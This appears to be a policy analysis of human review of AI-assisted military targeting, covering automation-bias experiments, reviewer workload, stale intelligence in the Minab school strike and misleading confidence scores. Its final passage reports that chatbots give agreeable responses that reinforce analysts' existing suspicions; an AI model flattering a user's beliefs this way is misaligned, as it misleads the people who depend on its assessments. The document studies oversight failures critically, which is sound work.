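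In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, a volunteer who rejected the chatbot's answer had to supply the correct number, but a reviewer who rejects a nomination only has to say no. A volunteer who rejected a wrong answer and then gave another wrong one failed the puzzle, though the same rejection by a reviewer could have prevented a wrongful strike. The study is a preprint, and none of its participants reviewed targets. It gives good evidence that people adopt wrong answers from AI, but much weaker evidence that a time limit makes reviewers approve more wrong nominations.

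### What carries over to soldiers

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | Missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions |
| Tactical Tomahawk test | 64 engineering students | More wrong choices when the first suggestion was wrong |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Changed their answer in 23% of cases |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Followed about 8% and 18% of wrong AI advice |
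| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 volunteers | Followed about 73% of the wrong answers they consulted |

Only the West Point study recruited people in military training, and these were cadets who had not yet served as officers. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. Their later work with Samotin gives such a reason, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

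The percentages therefore don't transfer to a targeting cell, but the effect probably occurs there too, because it has appeared in students, pilots and radiologists doing quite different work. The rate among real reviewers could be lower, since they know their task better and have more at stake. It could also be higher, because a fielded system may be right nearly every time, whereas about half the advice in the aircraft and chatbot experiments was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

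### When agreeing is free and refusing is costly

Suppose the analyst does think of the ladder. "Approve" is already highlighted on her screen. If she selects "reject", a form asks for a written reason and sends it to the head of the targeting cell, while an approval needs no reason. A drone has already left its patrol to follow the van and a planner has assigned a munition, because nearly every nomination is approved and waiting seems wasteful. To reject this one, she has to undo the work of several colleagues because of a shape that might be a ladder.

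Defaults save clicks, written objections help developers correct the software, and early preparation saves minutes that may matter. But together these arrangements reverse the burden of proof. Although the attacker is responsible for distinguishing a rocket launcher from a delivery van, the van remains a target unless the analyst can show that it is not one.

Two accidents with the Patriot air-defence system killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the deaths.

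Procedures can have this effect even when no individual is biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing instructions tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. They take a similar view of Lavender, whose use they say reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But they leave the effect of such instructions for future team experiments to test. None of the experiments described above penalized participants for refusing a recommendation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

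A unit can find out which problem it has by running an exercise in which reviewers record an anonymous private verdict on each nomination before entering the official one. If reviewers privately reject faulty nominations that they officially approve, they can see the errors and the organisation is suppressing their objections. If they approve the faulty nominations both times, the cause lies in their trust, their skill or the information they received.

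The organisational problem may become the psychological one over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, draw on Aristotle to argue that repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgement does. An analyst whose objections never have any effect may eventually stop forming them. Their account of habit is plausible, but they offer no measurements.

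### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

It is uncertain how often people reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. The trial counts suggest these figures are too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer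 would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

The aim, then, is for people to rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A simple measure of this is:

*selectivity = share of correct advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted*

Selectivity is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, so a reviewer who accepts or rejects everything scores zero. In the third Wharton experiment, volunteers working under ordinary conditions accepted 87.6 percent of the correct answers they consulted and 80.0 percent of the wrong ones, for a selectivity of under 8 percentage points. Others earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly and learned immediately whether they had been right. They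 accepted 92.2 percent of correct answers and 57.7 percent of wrong ones, for a selectivity of more than 34 points.

This is the largest improvement in the studies described here, and the volunteers accepted more of the good advice as well as rejecting more of the bad. Even with feedback, they accepted more than half the wrong answers. Reviewers of real targets rarely learn the truth so soon, if ever, but an exercise with known answers can provide that feedback.

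### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Training** helps, but only partly. In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that instruction about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone, so a second reviewer is no substitute for training. A short introduction to AI might even increase reliance, if people move along the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. But that curve compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how taking a course changes one person's reliance.

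Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that organisations favour training and new procedures even though these do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that aircraft interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions is not a dependable fix either. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

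**Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first** prevents the AI's recommendation from influencing that judgement. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and most kept their answer. The Wharton volunteers could consult the chatbot before answering and usually adopted its answer. The tasks differed too much to show whether the order explains the different results. Committing first can also make people stubborn about a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants with perfect practice scores switched after 18 percent of AI recommendations, and those with no correct practice answers after more than 25 percent.

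If an analyst receives only files that the system has nominated as targets, she knows its recommendation as soon as a file arrives. She can judge independently only if the queue also contains vehicles that the system examined and did not nominate, with labels and scores hidden until she has answered. This adds work, so a unit may have to limit it to a sample of cases.

**Showing alternatives** helps only if the alternatives are real. The Tomahawk students saw three ranked options and still tended to choose wrongly when the ranking was wrong. In response, the designers made the next prototype list every missile that could reach the target, without recommending any. This gave up the speed that the suggestions had provided. After studying pilots who faced icing in flight, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) similarly argued that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft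 without recommending an action.

A list of options can still determine the outcome in advance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. An officer choosing among three munitions for the van has several options but no reminder that it might be a delivery vehicle. The list should also include "do not attack" and "wait for another image."

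**Displaying uncertainty** works if people notice it and if it is accurate. The cadets relied less on an adviser described as still in testing, but the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. In the full nine-country sample, people with little trust in AI paid less attention to the description than those with more trust. Explanations may not help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best in that review made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

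### Assessment questions

**Does the reviewer judge before seeing the recommendation?** The buyer should watch reviewers work and note when the label, ranking and score appear on the screen. The supplier should be able to hide these until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, and the system should save both that first judgment and the final decision. If the work is too urgent to do this for every case, the armed force should do it for a random sample that includes objects the system did not nominate. The system is disqualified if it cannot hide its recommendation, or if reviewers almost always abandon their first judgment when the system disagrees, regardless of which was right.

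**Is refusing as easy as accepting?** The evidence is a timed comparison of the two that also counts the clicks, required explanations, people notified and preparations someone must reverse. Approval and refusal should require reasons of the same length, and "not enough evidence" should be an acceptable reason to refuse. The buyer should also ask what other staff do while a nomination awaits approval. The buyer should stop the purchase if approval is preselected, if only refusals need a justification, or if exercises show that reviewers officially approve nominations they privately reject.

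**Do reviewers' decisions change when the advice is deliberately wrong?** Testers should give comparable groups of reviewers the same cases with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. The group without advice shows how many errors come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from the advice. Suppose that reviewers without advice recognise 70 percent of the civilian vehicles, and reviewers with a wrong label recognise 30 percent. The wrong label has then reduced the number of civilian vehicles recognised by more than half. The test must include omissions, such as an ambulance that the system fails to flag, as well as false labels. The buyer should halt if nobody has run such a test with the people who will use the system, or if reviewers who receive wrong advice do much worse than those who receive none.

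## Too many decisions and too little time

A reviewer who rejects wrong recommendations in a trial, when she has ten minutes per file, may approve the same ones in a war, when she has one. Overload makes her less likely to examine a file and less likely to recognise an error in it. This happens even to careful, unbiased reviewers when there are too many files and too few people.

### How the bottleneck moves to the reviewer

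When people found and documented every target themselves, few nominations reached the person who had to approve them. If software speeds up that work and nothing else changes, nominations pile up awaiting approval. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes this happening in Gaza, drawing on investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Israeli sources told the outlets that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, roughly a 700-fold increase, and that reviewers became the bottleneck. One source compared the work to a factory, with no time to look closely at a target and superiors who judged staff by how many targets they produced.

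Amoroso and his co-authors distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. A nuclear missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and no commander can extend that. But a strike on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow can usually wait for a proper review. If a commander demands that reviewers keep up with a machine that nominates targets, the commander has created the scarcity and can end it by accepting fewer nominations or assigning more reviewers.

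The workload is easy to calculate. Suppose a unit has ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts:

*10 reviewers × 480 minutes = 4,800 minutes a day*

If 1,000 nominations arrive in a day, ten reviewers working eight hours each can spend at most 4.8 minutes on each one, with no time for meals, handovers or rereading a file. If a proper review takes half an hour, the ten can complete 160 a day, and 1,000 would require 63 reviewers. An armed force that buys the software without adding 53 reviewers cuts its reviews to about a sixth of their proper length, even if nobody intended to.

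One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. At that rate, the same ten reviewers could clear 14,400 nominations a day, so the backlog would disappear and the unit would appear to have spare capacity. But even a reviewer who stays calm under pressure cannot open the satellite images, read the intercepted calls and look for a second source in 20 seconds. This is a stronger reason for concern than the time limit in the Wharton experiment, which had an uncertain effect.

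### Why delays grow suddenly

Daily averages hide another problem, which is that nominations arrive unevenly. Suppose a single reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average, and cases arrive at random. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average turnaround, which includes both the wait and the review:

*average turnaround in hours = 1 ÷ (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)*

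When 6 files arrive an hour, the average turnaround is 10 minutes. When 11 arrive, it is 60 minutes, of which the file spends 55 waiting. Turnaround is six times as long, although arrivals have less than doubled. With 6 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is idle half the time, so she can absorb a sudden burst. With 11, she has almost no slack, so each burst leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear.

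The next table shows how much she could reduce the delay by dropping one check and shortening her average review from five minutes to four.

| Arrivals per hour | Turnaround with five-minute reviews | Turnaround with four-minute reviews | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
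| 11.5 | 120 minutes | 17 minutes | 103 minutes |

Skipping the one-minute check saves almost no time when the unit is quiet, but most of an hour near full load, so a supervisor who complains about delays puts heavy pressure on the reviewer to skip it. If files arrive at 12 an hour, the queue has no stable average length. At 15 an hour, it grows by 3 files an hour and reaches 24 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

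In the model, review times vary widely and the reviewer takes files in order. Real units put urgent cases first. Files may also arrive in bunches after a satellite pass, which makes the delays worse. If ten such reviewers shared a queue of 110 cases an hour, the average turnaround would be about 9 minutes instead of 60. They would still fall steadily behind if more than 120 cases arrived an hour.

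### Maven's speed, from exercises to Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in these exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison concerns efficiency, and the units fired their live rounds at practice targets. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

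In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later reported a total of more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That total covers 38 days, an average of about 340 targets a day.

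Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to conduct these strikes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools, which he did not name, had cut processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In these statements, neither man said how many nominations were rejected or how long reviewers spent on each.

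A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures don't show whether the new users review targets, nominate them or do something else.

Press reports give much larger numbers because they describe what Maven could process. Manson puts its capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media. A Washington Post report relayed by Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, gives fewer than 100 a day before Maven used any AI. American forces struck fewer than 500 targets a day on average, less than a tenth of the 5,000 figure. Reviewers may have rejected many candidates, or the system may never have run near its capacity, but the published figures don't show which.

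Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had suggested hundreds of targets and turned weeks of planning into real-time operations (*Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Washington Examiner). In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a more limited role for language models, which she says speed up the steps leading to a decision but do not find targets in images themselves.

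**Advocates' claims** are the most dramatic. According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. Working twelve hours a day, that person would have had about ten minutes per target, compared with roughly 50 to 100 hours of analysts' time in 2003, assuming a 40-hour week. If the claim is accurate, almost all the human work of preparing targets had been eliminated, though others may have reviewed the 2026 targets afterwards.

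An essay in War on the Rocks divides the first 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This assumes that officers made every decision that day, one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each decision, and commanders could have approved fixed targets well before the war. Neither the 86-second figure nor that day's strike on a school in Minab, which reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence, establishes how long officers spent reviewing each target.

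Manson's description of an army artillery targeter is the most direct account of review. The targeter began as a sceptic but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, reported second-hand, and it may not concern Iran. It fits the warning witnesses gave Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

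### Decision times in Ukraine

American officers set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Manson says its AI was poor at first because nobody had adapted it to snow or tanks, so companies retrained the algorithms overnight. Eventually, the Ukrainians sometimes acted to send a weapon within seconds of the Americans finding something. The Americans called what they shared "points of information", a term chosen to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. But if the Ukrainians fired within seconds, they had little time to check the information themselves.

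An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claims that cheap drones and AI have cut the time from detection to firing in Ukraine from days to minutes. This figure doesn't show how much time human reviewers lost, because the interval also includes sending the image, finding a weapon and passing on the order. A unit that cut the interval from six hours to thirty minutes by replacing telephone calls with a shared map could still give its reviewer twenty minutes for each case, which would be impossible if the whole interval were three minutes.

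The same piece reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera feeds, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The ten reviewers in the earlier example would have 2.8 minutes for each. However, many of these detections may never become nominations. Ukrainian officials also say that people validate targets and that Avengers filters information without replacing human judgement. The Cipher Brief raises rubber-stamping as a risk there but documents no case of it.

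### The military case for speed

Delay can also kill. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, said that intelligence about threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit, but that AI tools delivered it in two or three seconds during the Iran campaign, with people on the loop. He said his command had data indicating that this saved "a lot of aircraft" (Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026)). A crew flying towards an air-defence missile needs the warning at once. But this success does not justify approving strikes equally fast, because a false warning may only cause a detour, whereas a false nomination can kill civilians.

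Air defence is a better argument for letting a weapon act without waiting for approval. An article in The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without human approval for each engagement. In a mass attack, waiting for those approvals could lead to more deaths than letting the system fire under rules set in advance. The article supports keeping people in the loop for slow, high-stakes decisions. Its argument applies where the shortage of time is inherent, which includes some ground targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire, but usually not a command building.

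A more general argument is that AI gives people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement. Stanley argues that people and machines can also reduce errors by checking each other's work.

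### Where the saved time goes

Cukor's figures make it possible to test this promise. Suppose software eliminates the gathering entirely and the same analysts keep working the same hours. Compared with before,

*analysis time per target = 33 ÷ growth in the number of targets*

If the number of targets doesn't change, analysts can study each one 33 times as long. If it rises tenfold, the increase CSIS gives for the first day in Iran, they still have more than three times as long. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS says language models speed up the work another fivefold. If commanders used all of that speed to produce more targets, there would be fifty times as many, and analysts would have a third less time for each than before Maven. These multipliers are unverified, and Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection. Still, the same software can lengthen or shorten reviews, depending on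 how many targets commanders ask for.

Even this calculation understates the time pressure, because someone also has to check the machine's work. Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear early warning, the time needed to verify an AI alert could cancel out the time the AI saved. The War on the Rocks essay raises the same problem for targeting and proposes using a second AI to challenge each recommendation. This could help a hurried reviewer, but only if the second AI does not rely on the same faulty map or label.

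A US Air Force experiment shows that software can produce solutions faster than people can review them. The software matched weapons to targets that people had already identified. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, by Henley, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem. The Air Force says the software was as accurate as people overall, though in one case only 70 percent of recommendations were valid before an adjustment that would have raised this above 90 percent. If the software lists the best solutions first, a reviewer can read only those, but she then depends on its ranking.

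The public evidence is thin, but it suggests that the time saved in real operations has gone into more targets rather than more review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Stanley measured Maven's success in Iran by the number of targets struck.

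In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) are more optimistic about what AI could do. They propose using it to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions so that staff can concentrate on judgement. But the risks they list include less cross-checking and pressure to cut the time or people for complex judgements. They think speeding up the work seldom improves operations much unless commanders also change who validates and oversees it.

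If the time AI saves regularly improved review, civilian harm should fall, other things being equal. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The US military keeps secret how many strikes the algorithms assisted, so Maven's effect cannot be determined from changes in overall harm. A more direct test would compare how many minutes reviewers spend on each nominated target, and what share of deliberately planted errors they catch, before and after a unit adopts the system.

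### Assessment questions

**What is the minimum review time for each class of target, and who set it?** The buyer should ask for written minimums for targets such as a fixed depot, a moving vehicle and a person at home. These should be based on trials that test how many planted errors reviewers catch under different time limits. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors in fifteen minutes and 50 percent in five, the commander can see how many more errors a shorter review would miss. The commander who is accountable for civilian harm should set the minimum, because the supplier and the staff who nominate targets both benefit from a short one. The buyer should halt if nobody can produce the trial results or if logged reviews were shorter than the minimum. Where incoming missiles leave no time to review each target, the armed force should say so and show what limits it sets before activating the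 system.

**What happens when nominations arrive faster than reviewers can check them?** The armed force should multiply the number of nominations expected in the busiest hour by the minimum review time, then compare the result with the time available from the reviewers on duty. It should then run an exercise that doubles the rate of nominations for long enough to create a backlog. Reviewers may take urgent cases first and call in trained colleagues, while the remaining nominations wait or expire without approval. The system is disqualified if waiting nominations are approved automatically, if the staffing plan works only for an average hour, or if reviewers cope by cutting back their checks.

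**Can the system slow or stop its own output?** The supplier should demonstrate that the system limits how many nominations each reviewer receives and holds back new ones while the queue is full. The system should record what it holds back, because a bad ranking could leave the most urgent nomination waiting. Staff judged by the number of targets they produce should not be able to raise the limit. The buyer should reject a system that can restrict nominations only by shutting down the whole platform, because a commander is unlikely to do that in battle if the same screen shows friendly forces and no-strike zones.

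## Missing, stale or misleading information

A reviewer with half an hour for each file and no backlog can still approve a wrong nomination if nothing in the file gives the mistake away. Her chance of recognising an error has two parts:

*chance of recognising an error = chance that the file contains a sign of it × chance that the reviewer notices the sign*

If half of all wrong nominations leave a sign of the error in the file, a reviewer who notices every sign still catches only half of them. A reviewer who notices 80 percent of the signs catches 40 percent. Training and extra time mainly help reviewers notice more of the signs. Whether a sign appears at all depends on the people who built the database, designed the screen or wrote the summary.

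### Old data that looks current

A file on a building usually has several dates. A satellite took the picture on one day, an analyst labelled the building on another, and somebody edited the record on a third. If the screen shows only the latest date, a record that a clerk reformatted last week looks a week old, even if the photograph is from 2019. Combining sources can further hide how old the information is. Aircraft positions on a shared map may change every few seconds, while the outline of a compound has not been updated for years.

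How fast information goes stale depends on what it describes. Suppose that 2 percent of military compounds change their use each year. After seven years, the share of records that are out of date is

*1 − 0.98⁷ = 0.13*

About 130 of 1,000 records would then be wrong, although every one was correct when an analyst wrote it. A parked van with a 2 percent chance of driving off each minute has about a 13 percent chance of being gone after seven minutes. A rule such as "no imagery older than 30 days" would be needlessly strict for a bunker and useless for the van, so a reviewer needs to know the age of the evidence and how quickly that kind of target changes.

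### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries Bloomberg's figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. An early report by Common Dreams put the toll at 175 or more, and Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, still used 168 in July in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).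 The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and its number of children is close to Bloomberg's, but no independent body appears to have confirmed it name by name.

There is good physical evidence that the missiles were American. President Trump first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

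Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former US officials. American databases had listed the site for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Free Press Journal's summary, *Minab School Strike*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the rest of the compound. Satellite images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and playground markings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. Staff looked at the building again in later years and still did not correct the main record, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

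Some of these claims are better supported than others. The walls and the football field appear in commercial satellite images, which outsiders can examine. The claims about the 2019 note and the state of the database come from anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings also told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, but they may have been describing the same inquiry.

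The New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But the school's walls and playground were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them, or the staff may not have recognised what they were looking at. A newer photograph would have solved the first problem, but perhaps not the other two.

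The role of AI is unproven. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, and that it did not. That would be an error of omission, since the staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. It does not mean that Maven mistook a school for a barracks. Zee News reports no evidence that the system malfunctioned or chose the target by itself, and Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error.

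These accounts can all be true. Somebody failed to copy a note from one system to another, and others assumed that software would detect the gap, which its supplier says it was never designed to do. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). It is still not known whether Maven nominated or ranked the school, or what the person who approved the strike saw.

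More time alone might not have saved the school. Officials said the pace of the first day left less time for checks, but a reviewer who read the main record slowly would still have seen the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The reviewer also needed a reason to check another source, such as a recent commercial image. The Pentagon had specialists whose work included mapping civilians around proposed targets, but it had cut their numbers, and none of them reviewed the site.

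Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many stale records it misses, and it cannot check a target against a note in a database it has no access to.

The Pentagon's main investigation began in March, and its results remain unpublished. In July CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, officials were telling reporters that the main report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not appear before the midterm elections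 on November 3. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the work unfinished. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

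### Hidden sources and rejected options

A person reading the main record had no way of knowing that the analyst's 2019 note existed. Other omissions are deliberate. Software that merges hundreds of reports has to leave most of them out, and it may leave out the one that contradicts its conclusion. Suppose a file describes a building as a rocket store based on three reports. The software gave a low weight to a conflicting fourth report, an intercepted call about a delivery of school desks, and left it out, so the reviewer sees only the three reports that agree.

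Rejected interpretations disappear in the same way. If the software rated the building 55 percent likely to be a store and 40 percent likely to be a school, "store" is its best answer, but few commanders who saw both numbers would attack.

An opinion piece summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* makes a similar point about the night in 2011 when President Obama's advisers disagreed over whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. The author imagines software that combines their views into one probability, 63.7 percent. Two advisers at 60 and 65 percent have the same average as two at 30 and 95, but the second pair evidently disagree about something, and the president would want to know what it is.

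Leaving material out can protect an informant's identity and keep the volume small enough for a reviewer to read. But the system can still show that contrary evidence exists and name someone with the clearance to examine it.

### Two confirmations from one source

Reviewers often ask for a second source, which helps only if it can be right when the first one is wrong. Suppose that two sources each give a wrong answer in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. If the second merely repeats the first, both are wrong in 10 percent. Where the second source repeats the first half the time and is independent otherwise,

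*0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%*

A reviewer who counts on the 1 percent then faces more than five times the risk she thinks she does.

When the same information appears in different forms, people can easily miss that it came from one source. A single database entry may appear as a symbol on a map, a line in a legal adviser's summary and a label beside a drone image. If the map of protected sites also comes from that database, it will omit any school the database omits.

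Press coverage of Minab has the same weakness. The Free Press Journal, Zee News and Hindustan Times all describe stale data and excessive trust in AI, but they are retelling Bloomberg's investigation, so together they count as one account. Bloomberg's many sources strengthen that account, though some of those sources may know only what the Pentagon's inquiry concluded.

Language models could make false agreement more common. A piece on Head Topics predicts that American intelligence agencies will rely on the same few models and overlapping data, and that several assessments will agree because of this shared basis. It documents no case of this, but a buyer can check for it by asking which model each agency used.

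### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 90 percent of outputs marked 90 percent should be correct. Testers can check this by collecting 1,000 outputs marked 90 percent and counting the correct ones. If only 700 are correct, the system is overconfident.

A system that is well calibrated in testing may be poorly calibrated in a different setting. Suppose that software flags 90 percent of rocket launchers and mistakenly flags 10 percent of other vehicles. Its developers test it on a range where half the vehicles are launchers, but a unit then uses it in a city where launchers are rare.

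| Per 1,000 vehicles | Test range | City |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 500 | 20 |
| Launchers flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 16% |

The software recognises a launcher as well in the city as on the range, but in the city about five flags in six are wrong. If the screen still shows 90 percent beside each flag, it is badly misleading.

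Developers can correct for this if they know how rare launchers are in the new place. Unfamiliar appearances are harder to correct for. Software that has learned ten types of vehicle may assign one of the ten to any object, including a truck with scaffolding under snow, and its confidence score can remain high. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating confidence on data increasingly different from the training data. The estimates got worse with every method, though less with some than with others. The American cell supporting Ukraine had trouble with unfamiliar appearances when it dealt with snow and tanks.

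Confidence scores can also be accurate on average but too high for one type of target. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 90 percent, and 900 of them concern depots and 100 concern homes. If 846 of the depot outputs and 54 of the home outputs are correct, the system looks perfectly calibrated because 900 of the 1,000 are correct, even though it is right about homes only 54 percent of the time.

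Even a sound score may mislead reviewers if it doesn't measure what they need to know. A score of 92 percent might be the chance that a photograph shows a military compound, which doesn't indicate whether the compound is still there. People tend to defer to such numbers, so the label should make clear what the number measures.

### Fluent text and the Chinese ship

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow, and a likely sentence can be false. If a report form has a field for cargo, the model may enter something plausible without any evidence. It may also drop a qualification, for example by shortening "pumps, possibly usable for enrichment" to "enrichment pumps". Both nouns still have a source, but the doubt is gone. Human clerks make such mistakes too, but a rushed human report often looks rushed, whereas a model's prose is equally polished whether the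 evidence is strong or weak.

The analyst's own suspicions can make this worse. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' agreeable responses give users false confidence and keep them within their existing beliefs. An analyst who already suspects smuggling could become more confident because the chatbot repeats her suspicion in better prose.

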